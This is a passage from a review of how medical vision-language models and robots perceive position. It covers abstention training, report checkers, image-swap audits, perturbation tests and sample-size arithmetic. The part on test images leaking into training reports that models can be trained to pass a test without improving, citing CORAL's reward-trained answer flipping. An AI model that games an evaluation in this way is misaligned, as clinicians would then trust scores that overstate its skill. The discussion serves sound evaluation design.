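*RAU* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from people who label scans. The model receives a reference scan with labelled organs alongside a new scan, and has to identify which labelled organ matches a marked region. Most of the researchers work at United Imaging Intelligence, the company that demonstrated the ultrasound robot.

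Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CT scans in two stages. The model first learned from worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then generated its own answers and was rewarded for correct ones (reinforcement learning). The table shows how often it chose the right label, including on two types of image absent from this training.

| Version | CT (20 labels) | MRI (17 labels) | Heart-vessel X-rays (26 labels) |
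|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.6% | 19.5% | 13.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 64.1% | 67.6% | 33.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.7% | 72.9% | 48.4% |

The untrained model also had the reference scan, so the example alone helped little. Connecting the model to SAM2, a general tool for outlining objects, and training the two together raised labelling accuracy on CT to 89.4%. This was the best score obtained, so a typical run may do worse.

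To check whether the system used the layout of the reference, they cut each reference image into an upper and a lower half and rearranged them. They measured the match between the system's outline A and the correct outline B with the Dice score,

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

which runs from 0 to 1. It fell from 0.72 to 0.21 on CT, which is strong evidence that the system relies on the reference's layout. But this could be a weakness in unusual patients. If the reference shows ordinary anatomy and the patient's organs are reversed, the reference may lead the model to the wrong side, much as an anatomical prior would. Mirrored scans would be a good test of this.

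*RAU* also suggests that reinforcement learning gives a model a more general skill than supervised training does. The version with SAM2 scored 85.1% on CT but only 34.0% on bone X-rays, which were new to the system, when it started from the supervised model. When it started from the model trained with reinforcement learning, it scored 89.4% and 61.9%. Supervised training on worked answers also carried over poorly in general spatial tests.

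Very large amounts of ordinary medical data can also help. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* presents MAIRA-X, a model trained on 3.1 million chest X-ray studies that also reports where tubes and lines are. Nine radiologists reviewed 600 studies without knowing which reports were AI-generated. The critical error rate was 4.6% for the AI reports and 3.0% for the original reports. The paper calls these rates comparable, but a sample of this size cannot rule out a substantial difference. The rates also cover all critical errors, so they do not show how many were spatial.

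The evidence for adding 3D input is weaker. Depth images had mixed results in robotics, where knowing the cameras' positions mattered more. On SpatialMed's direction questions, Med3DVLM, which received whole scans, did slightly worse than LLaVA-Med, which received three slices. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of 3D input, but it gives no reason to expect that a full scan alone will solve the problem.

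### Training a model to say that nothing is there

A detector trained only on images that contain a target may learn to draw a box every time. *CFCamo* (Li, Yoshie and Ieiri, 2026) studied this with photographs of camouflaged objects, such as animals. The researchers used editing software to remove the object from each photograph and fill in the background. Seg-R1, an earlier model, still drew a box on 38% of the edited images in the largest test set, although the prompt allowed it to answer that nothing was there.

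Their own method trains a model on each original together with its edited copy. Let D be 1 if the model draws a box and A be 1 if it abstains, with the subscript o for the original and e for the edited copy. The part of the reward that teaches abstention is

R = D_o − D_e + 2(A_e − A_o) + D_o × A_e.

A model that draws a box on the original and abstains on the copy scores 4. A model that always draws a box or always abstains scores 0.

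The table shows results on 2,026 pairs. Both trained versions used the same low-cost training method.

| Model | Draws a box on the original | Abstains on the edited copy | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 73.9% | 88.7% | 64.6% |
| Trained only on images with a target | 99.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Trained on matched pairs | 94.0% | 94.2% | 88.2% |

Across three test sets, the main version of CFCamo did both in 80.0% to 90.8% of pairs, compared with 1.4% to 5.2% for a version trained without the edited copies. Training without those copies nearly eliminated the original model's ability to abstain. The resulting model still did about as well as CFCamo on the standard tests, which could not reveal the problem because every image in them contains a target.

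Supervised fine-tuning alone did not solve the problem. With three times as many training examples of detection as of abstention, the model abstained on 49.2% of the edited copies in one test set. With the ratio reversed, it abstained on all of them but found a target in only 16.4% of the originals.

There are two reasons to be cautious about CFCamo's score. Any valid box on the original image counts as a detection, even if it is in the wrong place. The same software also edited the training and test images, so the model may have learned to recognise traces of the editing. Testing it on real photographs without a target would show whether it had.

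Li, Yoshie and Ieiri did not test scans or robot cameras. The method might suit a model that looks for small lung nodules, but most scans would contain none. At the rates in the table, if 10,000 scans contained 100 nodules, the method would detect 94 of them and raise about 570 false alarms. Abstaining when nothing is visible also does not help when a model detects a nodule but cannot reliably tell which side it is on. Solving that problem would require the model's confidence to be lower when it is wrong.

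### Checking a report against the image

A developer can also leave the drafting model unchanged and add a checker. A checker that reads only the text cannot catch a report that gives the wrong side throughout, so a useful checker needs evidence from the image. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes one called RAD-LINTER. An image classifier scores nine findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, and a small language model flags disagreements between the scores and the report. For example, a fluid score of 0.6 or more conflicts with a report that says "no effusion".

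The researchers took one report that stated a finding and one that did not, and paired each with a high and a low score. Two of the four pairs were consistent and two were not, so a checker that used only the report or only the score would get 50%. RAD-LINTER got 98.5% right across 131 of these groups of four, compared with 80.5% for a set of keyword rules given the same information. On a second test with less selective criteria for including reports, RAD-LINTER got 93.4% and the keyword rules got 75.3%.

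RAD-LINTER does not check laterality. Each finding has a single score with no side, so a report that put fluid in the right lung instead of the left would pass. A version that checked sides would need separate scores for left and right, and a classifier that assigned them correctly. The CT agent's detector could supply evidence of side for organs, but it would need training to find diseases.

So far, the high accuracy is also little evidence of how well RAD-LINTER would work in clinical use. The scores in each test pair came from a different patient, and software generated the correct answers. Cheng and colleagues had not yet tested RAD-LINTER on images with their own reports, which they name as the next step. They had changed its training after an earlier version scored between 51% and 59% on the main test, so they had seen some test results before settling on the final design.

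### Explicit geometry or further training?

Supporters of explicit geometry can point to the CT agent's accuracy and to the record it keeps. If the agent gives a wrong answer, an engineer can see whether it misread the question or misplaced a box. But modular systems are not always easy to inspect. The *MedVersa* preprint acknowledges that interactions between the system's models can obscure the reasoning behind a diagnosis. The CT agent is easier to follow because its components exchange organ names and coordinates, which a person can check against the scan.

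The main argument for further training is that a pipeline is limited by its components. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that conventional tools for outlining organs can fail when a hospital uses a different scanner, and that methods that align a scan with a template are unreliable for thin vessels and catheters. Their own system, *RAU*, transferred to several new types of image, while Abel and colleagues tested their detector only on scans like those it had trained on. But *RAU* combines a language model with SAM2, so its best results support combining the two approaches more than using end-to-end training alone.

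The designs differ most on questions that nobody planned for. Suppose a surgeon asks whether a tumour touches the portal vein. The CT agent has no rule for contact, so it should decline. A model that answers directly will probably respond, but if it gets only 52% of simple left-right questions right, the surgeon has little reason to trust it. Abel and colleagues say that developers can add tools for measurement and 3D scans, but each addition would need its own data and testing, and the system would still decline questions that its tools don't cover.

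A modular system can also fail to detect that a question is outside its range. The CT agent checks whether it supports the organs named in the question, but the language model might change "behind" to "below" to fit the available relations. The system would then compute an exact answer to the wrong question. Showing the user the extracted triple and its reference frame with the answer would make this mistake easier to notice.

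Developers could combine the designs by sending supported questions to the geometry and the rest to the model. If c is the share of supported questions, overall accuracy is

c × a_g + (1 − c) × a_m,

where a_g is the accuracy of the geometry and a_m that of the model. With c at 50% and the scores from the CT test, the result is about 73%. A user who saw only the combined answers could not tell which half to trust. It would be safer to label the model's answers as unverified, or to withhold them.

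The evidence favours explicit geometry for identifying which side an organ is on in a CT slice, because the possible answers are few and a rule can cover them all. The case would weaken if a directly trained model matched the agent on the same data, including mirrored scans and scans from other hospitals. The choice is more complicated for robots because declining to answer has different consequences. A radiologist who gets no answer can look at the scan, but a robot that is already moving needs a safe default, and stopping is not always safe if it is holding something heavy over a person.

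## Which tests show whether a model is reading the image?

The clearest sign that a model is reading an image is that its answer changes when a new image makes the old answer wrong, and otherwise stays the same. Accuracy on ordinary scans cannot show this, because a model can score well by giving the usual answer. In a 2026 audit of chest X-ray questions, one multimodal model answered "yes" whatever the image, and a language model that received no images outscored two models that did. Four systems did use the X-rays, but when testers replaced an X-ray they had answered correctly with one that made the answer wrong, they still gave the old answer about half the time.

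### Why accuracy is not enough

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. In 452 of these, the X-ray showed the finding that the question named, so always answering "yes" would score 100%. The researchers ran MedGemma-27B without images as a control, and it scored 91.8% on these 452 questions. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of all the questions about whether a finding was present, so its usual answer happened to be the correct one for this set.

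Comparisons with radiologists can mislead for the same reason. Three radiologists read 80 X-rays that all showed the finding in question and scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. LLaVA-Med-7B, the model that always answered "yes", scored 100%. On a set of 200 X-rays, half of them without the finding, two of the radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and no system scored above 73.0%. The radiologists saw the X-rays at a higher resolution than the systems did, which may have widened the gap.

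Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always giving one answer. It averages a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. But balanced accuracy does not show what a correct answer depended on. A model that correctly reports pneumonia might be detecting the disease or only the tubes that very ill patients tend to have, and a tester has to change the image to find out which.

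### Swapping the X-ray and keeping the question

Five of the eight systems were multimodal models. Two language models, MedGemma-27B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, received only the question. RAD-DINO, an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding, received only the X-ray. Of the questions, 1,852 asked whether a finding was present, and the other 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray.

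Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question fixed and used up to nine versions of the image:

- the original X-ray
- two swaps, which replaced it with another patient's X-ray that had either the same label for the finding ("present" or "absent") or the opposite label
- three occlusions, which covered the region a radiologist had marked, a region of the same size in a corner, or one in a comparable position, usually on the other side of the chest
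- three replacements, which were no image at all, random noise, and a photograph of a cat.

The main results come from the two swaps, and count only the questions that a system had answered correctly with the original X-ray. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of those answers that stay the same after a same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change after an opposite-label swap. The combined score is

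OFR − (100 − UAR).

Qwen3-VL-32B kept 74.3% of its correct answers after a same-label swap, so it changed 25.7% of them although the correct answer was still the same. After an opposite-label swap, it changed 48.4%. Its combined score is therefore

48.4 − (100 − 74.3) = 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7.

In other words, a change of label made it change about 23 more answers in every hundred than a change of patient alone.

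The average of UAR and OFR is also the system's accuracy on the replacement X-rays, because an answer that was right for the original should stay the same after a same-label swap and change after an opposite-label swap. This accuracy is about 61% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A system that guesses, or always gives the same answer, gets 50% and a combined score of zero.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | UAR | OFR | Combined score |
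|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B, no image | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, no image | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| RAD-DINO, image only | 72.2% (1,852 questions) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

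MedGemma-27B beat LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B without being given any X-rays. Its score excludes 251 questions that it declined to answer, but counting those as wrong would still leave it ahead, at 49.8%. On the 1,976 questions that require the X-ray, the systems that used images did better than this control. Gemma-4-26B beat it by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, while MedGemma-1.5-4B beat it by only 4.6.

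Results for Mistral-Small-4-119B show why a tester needs both swaps. The model changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new image had a different label and 13.6% when it had the same label, so its answers responded to the new image without following the finding. *JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical licensing exams, gives an example of the same problem. A model answered "right atrium" with the image and "left atrium" without it, but the correct answer was the right ventricle.

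The swaps are imperfect evidence because replacement X-rays can also differ from the original in the patient's position, other diseases and medical devices, and a model could be responding to any of these. When Lotfinia and colleagues counted only swaps that matched the original's view, the four image-using systems had combined scores of 16.1 to 33.5, so the view does not explain the whole effect. Each system also stayed in its category (using the image, ignoring it or unstable) on 1,380 questions about X-rays from another hospital. The audit included no closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra, although anyone who can send a model questions and images could run the swaps.

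The audit provides little evidence about whether models perceive position. The most relevant questions were about report sentences, 80 of which had an altered location and 80 an altered device position. Across all the sentences, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B were about 29 points more accurate than MedGemma-27B, but their balanced accuracy was less than one point higher. Most of the sentences contained an error, so the two models probably gained mainly by answering "no" more often.

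#### Why removing the image is a weaker test

When the X-ray was replaced by noise or the cat image, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B said "no" to every question about a finding that they answered. They therefore kept all their correct "no" answers and lost all their correct "yes" answers. Accuracy would drop to zero on a test that used only X-rays with a finding, but would not drop on one that used only X-rays without a finding. The size of the drop depends on the model's default answer and the mix of questions, as well as on how the model uses real X-rays.

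A no-image control is still easy to run and useful for finding questions that a model can answer without the picture. It also shows whether the model reports that an image is missing. Gemma-4-26B usually did, responding in 1,562 cases that the cat photograph contained no chest. Most models in the mirage study instead described pictures they had not received.

### Hiding the finding

A swap shows whether an answer depends on the image, but not which part it depends on. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by covering the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. A black rectangle might confuse a model wherever it is, so they also tested a rectangle of the same size in another comparable position. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed.

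| System | Finding covered | Comparable region covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Covering the finding mattered more for all four models, but only slightly for Qwen3-VL-32B. An unchanged answer does not prove that the model made no use of the finding. RAD-DINO changed the fewest answers but had the best swap score. Its answers evidently depended on the X-ray, but much of the information it used lay outside the marked region. That information could be legitimate evidence, such as disease in the other lung, or a shortcut.

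The radiologists' results are also a reason not to expect every answer to change. When they read X-rays with the finding covered, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers and another changed 13.3%. Many of the rectangles used to cover the findings were also badly placed. Two radiologists checked 120 of them. One judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that 47 did. A tester should therefore have several radiologists check the regions to be covered before the test, and compare the model with people who read the same covered images.

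Confidence did not help identify the answers that depended on the marked region. Gemma-4-26B's average confidence was 97.9% on correct answers that changed when the finding was covered and 99.7% on those that did not. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the averages were 82.3% and 93.5%. This is not very surprising, because less confident answers are easier to change, but it means a hospital cannot use high confidence as a substitute for testing. The language-based systems were also badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 25 to 51 percentage points.

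### Testing with the prompt that staff will use

A model may use an image when it has no other source of information but largely ignore it when text is also available. In *ModaLens* (2026), Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues tested this on the multimodal version of MedGemma-27B. They asked 14 questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays, then replaced the X-ray, usually with another of the same patient. The model changed 20.94% of its answers when it had only the image and question, but 4.26% when it also had the original radiology report.

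These rates are not directly comparable with the audit's, because the correct answer stayed the same in most of the swaps. More worryingly, with the report present and a slightly different prompt, the model changed its answer no more often when the swap changed the label for the finding in question (4.30% of 9,347 swaps) than when it did not (4.81%). Warning the model that the report might be wrong made no clear difference.

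Following the report may be reasonable if the report is accurate and current, but it is dangerous if the model is meant to catch errors in the report or if the report describes an older scan. If a hospital's software sends the model a previous report or the doctor's order, the hospital should include that text in the swap tests.

Consistent answers can also be falsely reassuring, because a model that makes little use of the image has one less source of variation in its answers. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested whether medical models give the same answer when the question is reworded. MedGemma-27B did so relatively often, but its answers with and without the real image also agreed 84–89% of the time.

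### Nine tests of spatial perception

The same approach can test position if the tester changes the image in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer. The table describes nine such tests. Its pass criteria are proposals based on the evidence so far, not published standards.

| Test | What it can detect | What would count as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flip or rotate the image and recompute the answer | Fixed answers and reliance on usual layout | The model answers both versions correctly, about equally often in every orientation |
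| Replace organ names with markers | Whether names mislead the model or it cannot compare positions | Accuracy is high with markers and no lower with names |
| Use scans of reversed or post-surgical anatomy | Reliance on textbook anatomy in real patients | Accuracy falls no more than radiologists' accuracy does |
| Cover the finding | Dependence on the wrong part of the image | Covering the finding changes clearly more answers than covering an equal area elsewhere |
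| Lower the contrast in steps | Missed faint findings and guessing | The model is right while radiologists can see the finding, then says that it cannot tell |
| Add clutter behind a fixed object | Failure to separate an object from its background | The model gives the same position with clutter, and "absent" when only clutter remains |
| Move the camera | Memorised positions in the picture | The robot still reaches the right object, and answers about clearance stay correct |
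| Pair collisions with near misses | Too many alarms or too few | The model labels both members of the pair correctly |
| Remove the image | Answers based only on the question | The model says that the image is missing, and does much better with it than without it |

#### Flips, rotations and markers

To recompute an answer, the tester moves the coordinates with the pixels. A left-right flip simply reverses the answer to a left-right question about the picture, but a rotation takes more care. In a picture H pixels tall, measured from the top left corner, a quarter turn clockwise moves a point (x, y) to

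(H − 1 − y, x).

Suppose a 512-pixel-square CT slice shows the liver at (180, 250) and the spleen at (390, 260), so the liver is left of the spleen. After a quarter turn clockwise, the liver is at (261, 180) and the spleen at (251, 390). The liver is clearly above the spleen but only 10 pixels to its right. That gap is too small for a left-right question, so the tester should drop the question or ask about above and below instead.

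When a question uses the patient's frame of reference, the prompt or file also has to state the display convention. If the image is flipped and the prompt or file correctly labels the flip, the answer should stay the same.

The tester should count an original image and its mirrored version as a pair, and mark the pair correct only if the model gets both right. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer, mostly "left", to both versions for 46.0% of left-right questions. Mirroring swaps left and right, so only one answer in each of those pairs can be right. If s is the share of pairs with the same answer, accuracy on individual images can be as high as 1 − s/2, but pair accuracy cannot exceed 1 − s. With s at 46%, a model could score up to 77% on individual images but at most 54% on pairs.

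Results should also be reported for each orientation, because an average can hide failures on some of them. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) used eye charts whose symbols faced right, left, up or down. Every model read at least 88% of the right-facing symbols correctly. Gemini in its fast mode, however, read only 11.0% of those facing left, 1.4% of those facing down and none facing up, as might happen if it answered "right" nearly every time. Claude failed on symbols facing up but read all of those facing down.

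Testing with markers helps explain why a model fails on flipped scans. A model that does well with markers but badly with organ names, as GPT-4o did in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, can at least compare positions. If a model fails with both, as Llama 3.2 did, it has a more basic problem that medical training alone is unlikely to fix.

#### Contrast and clutter

To make a finding fainter, a tester can blend it into the tissue around it. If b is the brightness of the surrounding tissue and v that of a pixel in the finding, the new brightness is

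v′ = b + k(v − b).

The tester lowers k from 1, which leaves the finding unchanged, to 0, which makes it invisible. This is better than dimming the whole picture, because software that rescales brightness before the model receives the picture could undo the dimming. Radiologists should read the same series of images so the tester knows at what point the right answer becomes "I can't tell".

General image damage is a less specific test. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) includes blur, random noise, compression and patches covering 30% of the picture among its test conditions. These can show how well a model performs on poor images, but they damage the object and its background together, so a drop in accuracy does not show whether the model has trouble separating the two.

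Adding clutter addresses this more directly. On a chest X-ray, the tester could leave a small nodule in place and add wires or a denser pattern of ribs. In a robot's camera image, the tester could leave a cup on the table and add boxes behind it. The clutter must not cover the object, or the test would measure how the model handles occlusion instead. The tester should also include images with the clutter but not the object, because a model that always reports a nodule would otherwise pass.

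#### Camera positions and near misses

Moving a robot's camera is similar to flipping a scan, except that only some of the answers should change. A cup that appeared to the left of a bottle may now appear to its right, but the distance between the robot's arm and the table stays the same. A good test asks both kinds of question about the same scene. The tester can calculate the correct answers from the recorded positions of the objects, robot and camera.

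To create a near miss, the tester starts with a scene in which the arm touches a cabinet, then moves the arm back a few centimetres and changes nothing else. Scoring by pairs again prevents a model from passing by always giving the same answer. In simulation with four cameras, GPT-5.5 raised false alarms on 74% of near misses. At that rate, it could get at most 26% of such pairs right, even if it caught every collision.

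"Hard negatives" are examples that look much like a positive case but have a different correct answer. For medical images, Zafar and colleagues find them automatically by searching for the most similar image that has a different answer. If that image was paired with a different question, swapping it in may not change the answer to the original question. Moving a robot arm in a simulator, or removing a nodule from a scan with editing software, avoids this uncertainty but can leave visible traces of the editing.

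### What to report

*SPARC-Rad*, by Tripathi and colleagues, provides a good template for reporting results. Radiology trainees wrote its 300 questions by hand to test the position and identity of normal structures. The questions cover X-rays (114), CT (98) and MRI (88) across five areas of the body. The paper describes the test but reports no model scores.

Tripathi and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each type of imaging, each area of the body and each type of reasoning, such as identifying a structure, finding it, naming its side or relating it to another. They also suggest reporting the accuracy of the worst group. Suppose a model gets 95% of the questions right in four areas but only 40% of the 54 on bones and joints. Its overall accuracy is still 85%, but an orthopaedic clinic would learn very little from that figure.

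Scores on small groups of questions are uncertain. If a model scores 80% on all 300 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.5 points either way, but for the same score on 54 questions it is almost 11. The lowest score among several small groups also tends to be low partly by chance. A low score in one group is therefore a good reason to test that group further before drawing a firm conclusion.

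To compare two models on the same questions, Tripathi and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If b questions went in favour of the first model and c in favour of the second, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 would be unusual if the models were equally good. Suppose one model gets 240 questions right and the other 225. If they split the disputed questions 20 to 5, the statistic is 9.0 and the difference is convincing. If the split is 60 to 45, it is 2.1, and the same 15-question lead could easily be due to chance.

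A report should also count each type of error separately. Saying a tube is on the right when it is on the left is a different error from not giving a side, although SPARC-Rad counts both as wrong. A second AI model grades the free-text answers and people review unclear cases, so the report should name the grading model and say how often people overruled it. It should also give the tested model's exact version, the prompt, the date and the original answers, because an update can make old results irrelevant.

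Because the scans show normal anatomy, a model could answer some of the left-right questions from textbook knowledge. Adding a mirrored copy of each scan, with the answer recomputed, would help show whether the model is reading the image or relying on that knowledge.

### Objections to these tests

#### Flipped scans are unnatural

Images of upside-down abdomens may be absent from a model's training data and may never come up in hospital use. A model could therefore fail such a test because the image is unfamiliar rather than because its spatial perception is poor. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their black rectangles and swapped X-rays.

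The objection is a good reason not to treat a score on flipped scans as an error rate for patients, but it explains the failures less convincingly. GPT-4o could compare markers on the same flipped and rotated slices, so the unusual orientation did not prevent it from judging position. Some orientation changes also happen in practice, such as when a doctor turns an endoscope or a scanner uses a different display convention.

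Tests on real patients with unusual anatomy are the best answer to the objection. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 200 images in which nobody had flipped or edited the anatomy. Half showed naturally occurring variants, such as reversed organs, fused kidneys and extra fingers, and the other half were matching images of ordinary anatomy.

| Viewer | Ordinary anatomy | Unusual anatomy |
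|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 69.9% | 33.0% |
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |

GPT-5 gave the answer that fits ordinary anatomy on 49.1% of the images showing unusual anatomy. When two kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two kidneys in 96% of cases. Telling the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised most of their scores by 4 to 14 points but did not close the gap.

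This is strong evidence that learned expectations cause errors on natural images too. It is weaker evidence about position, because many of the questions ask for a count. Newer models may do better. The collection contains natural variants, so a hospital would have to add its own post-surgical cases, such as a patient with one kidney removed.

#### Test images leak into training data

Many medical tests reuse public scans, which developers also use for training. MedGemma's developers trained it on X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, the collection that supplied most of the audit's images. Tripathi and colleagues took their scans from a public archive and warn that models' training data may have included them.

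Changing the image offers some protection against memorisation. If a scan is mirrored, the correct answer reverses, so a model that has memorised the original answer will get it wrong. But a developer can train on mirrored scans too, and the model may then learn to pass the test without improving more broadly.

Zafar and colleagues' model, CORAL, suggests that this is a real risk. They rewarded a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for changing its answer when a similar image replaced the original. Its accuracy on four medical tests rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. But when they shuffled patches of each image, CORAL kept the same answer 69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the starting model. Training on one kind of image change therefore did not make it more sensitive to another. The sample was only 400 questions, and the training and test questions shared some source collections, which could also have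 inflated the accuracy gain.

The best protection is to use scans and robot recordings that have never been public, and to keep some types of change secret until the final test. Testers also need to replace their questions from time to time, because a developer who sees repeated scores can gradually adjust a model to fit the questions.

#### Passing does not prove that a model is safe

A model could pass all nine tests and still miss a tumour, misread a doctor's request or respond too slowly to stop a robot. The audit used yes-or-no questions, but hospitals mainly want models that write reports. A model may use the image differently when it writes at length. Tripathi and colleagues say SPARC-Rad cannot replace clinical validation, and recommend adding scans with disease, testing at other hospitals, trials with new patients and monitoring after deployment.

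Failing one of these tests is more informative than passing it. If a model gives the same left-right answer for a scan and its mirror image, at least one answer is wrong, however well the model does on other tests. A buyer can therefore use these tests to reject a model, or to limit what it is allowed to do, before paying for a much more expensive clinical trial.

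## How much testing is enough before deployment?

To show with 95% confidence that a model names the wrong side in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, a hospital needs about 3,000 independent cases without an error. Even a sample this large would probably include nobody with reversed organs, so testers have to seek out cases of rare anatomy. Robot developers can do the same calculation with hours or encounters, but a thousand runs in one room are much weaker evidence than the same number in different rooms. The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error could do and how often people would catch it.

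### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a model has a true error rate of p and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees no errors, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, using a 5% cut-off, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

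p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication, for any series of more than 30 cases. No errors in 300 cases means an error rate below about 1%, and none in 3,000 means a rate below about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower than these limits.

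Even one error during testing increases the number of cases needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on control software trained by reinforcement learning, gives the general formula for the upper limit on the error rate. After k errors in N trials, the limit is the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. For rare errors, this is about 4.7/N after one error and 6.3/N after two, so a tester who finds two errors needs about 6,300 cases to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000.

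A good model can also fail a test that allows no errors by chance. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. A sensible plan therefore uses a larger sample and allows a few errors.

The tester has to choose the sample size in advance. A tester who restarted the count after every error would eventually see 3,000 correct answers in a row, after about 20 attempts on average, even if the model's error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that limits calculated for a fixed sample do not account for stopping early. Sequential tests do, and one that compares two robot controllers needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier procedures.

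Rejecting a model usually takes far fewer cases than approving one. GPT-5.5 raised false alarms on 10 of 12 near misses in real recordings. That is enough to decide, without testing 3,000 more cases, that it should not control a robot's brakes.

### Why a random sample misses unusual anatomy

Estimates of how many people have reversed organs vary with the population and the definition. *Prevalence and cardiovascular phenotypes of dextrocardia and situs inversus among 277,396 adults* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found situs inversus in 38 people, or 1.4 per 10,000, at health check-ups in Beijing. In 29 of the 38, about 1 per 10,000 adults checked, the heart also pointed to the right. The same paper cites worldwide estimates from 1 in 6,500 to 1 in 25,000. *Gastric cancer in a situs inversus totalis patient* cites a higher figure, 1 in 3,834, from chest X-rays in Japan. One in 10,000 is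 therefore a reasonable round number, though perhaps a little low.

| Share of people with reversed organs | Expected number among 3,000 patients | Chance that the sample has none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1.4 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 1 in 3,834 | 0.8 | 46% |

Suppose the test asks which side of the patient's body each organ is on. A model that always answered from textbook anatomy would be wrong for every patient with reversed organs, but only one patient in 10,000 has them. The model would probably make no errors on 3,000 random patients, and the hospital would correctly conclude that its average error rate was below 1 in 1,000.

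The hospital therefore needs a separate limit on the error rate for these patients. To show that the rate is below 5%, it must test 60 of them without an error, and finding that many by random sampling would take about 600,000 people. Even the Beijing group's 38 cases could support a limit of only about 8%.

Hospitals can find more cases by searching old reports and pooling scans with other hospitals. They can also add mirrored scans of ordinary patients, as long as the file or prompt describes the display as standard. Mirrored scans can't fully replace real cases, because real patients may have other anatomical differences. The patient in the gastric cancer report, for example, also had unusual intestines and blood vessels.

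Testers should oversample rare situations that are likely to mislead the model. For scans, these include missing or transplanted kidneys, organs displaced by a tumour, misplaced tubes, very faint findings and files that use the less common display convention. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends documenting tests on anatomy outside the training data before a model leaves silent testing.

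*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* shows how testing a tool on a selected group of patients can expose a weakness. The children had osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones break easily. In 86 cases, at least five radiologists disagreed with the tool, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. The tool had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76. These figures cover only disagreements, so they do not give the tool's overall accuracy. A random sample of children would have included very few with the disease.

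A test with many rare cases no longer represents the hospital's usual patients. To estimate the overall error rate, the tester multiplies each group's error rate e_g by its share w_g of real patients and adds the results:

e = Σ w_g × e_g.

If a model is wrong for 0.1% of ordinary patients and for everyone with reversed organs, its overall error rate is only 0.11%, compared with 0.10% for ordinary patients alone.

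### Hours, encounters and rooms

For a robot, the rule of three works with time as well as with cases. If collisions happen at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 5% gives

λ ≈ 3/T.

Supporting a claim of fewer than one collision per 1,000 hours takes 3,000 collision-free hours. A single robot working eight hours a day would need just over a year.

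Encounters with people are often a better unit than hours. If a person comes near the robot once every ten hours, 3,000 hours of testing include only 300 encounters, which would support an upper limit of 1% on the chance of a collision per encounter. If the robot then moved to a busy corridor with 20 encounters an hour, that limit would allow an average of one collision every five hours.

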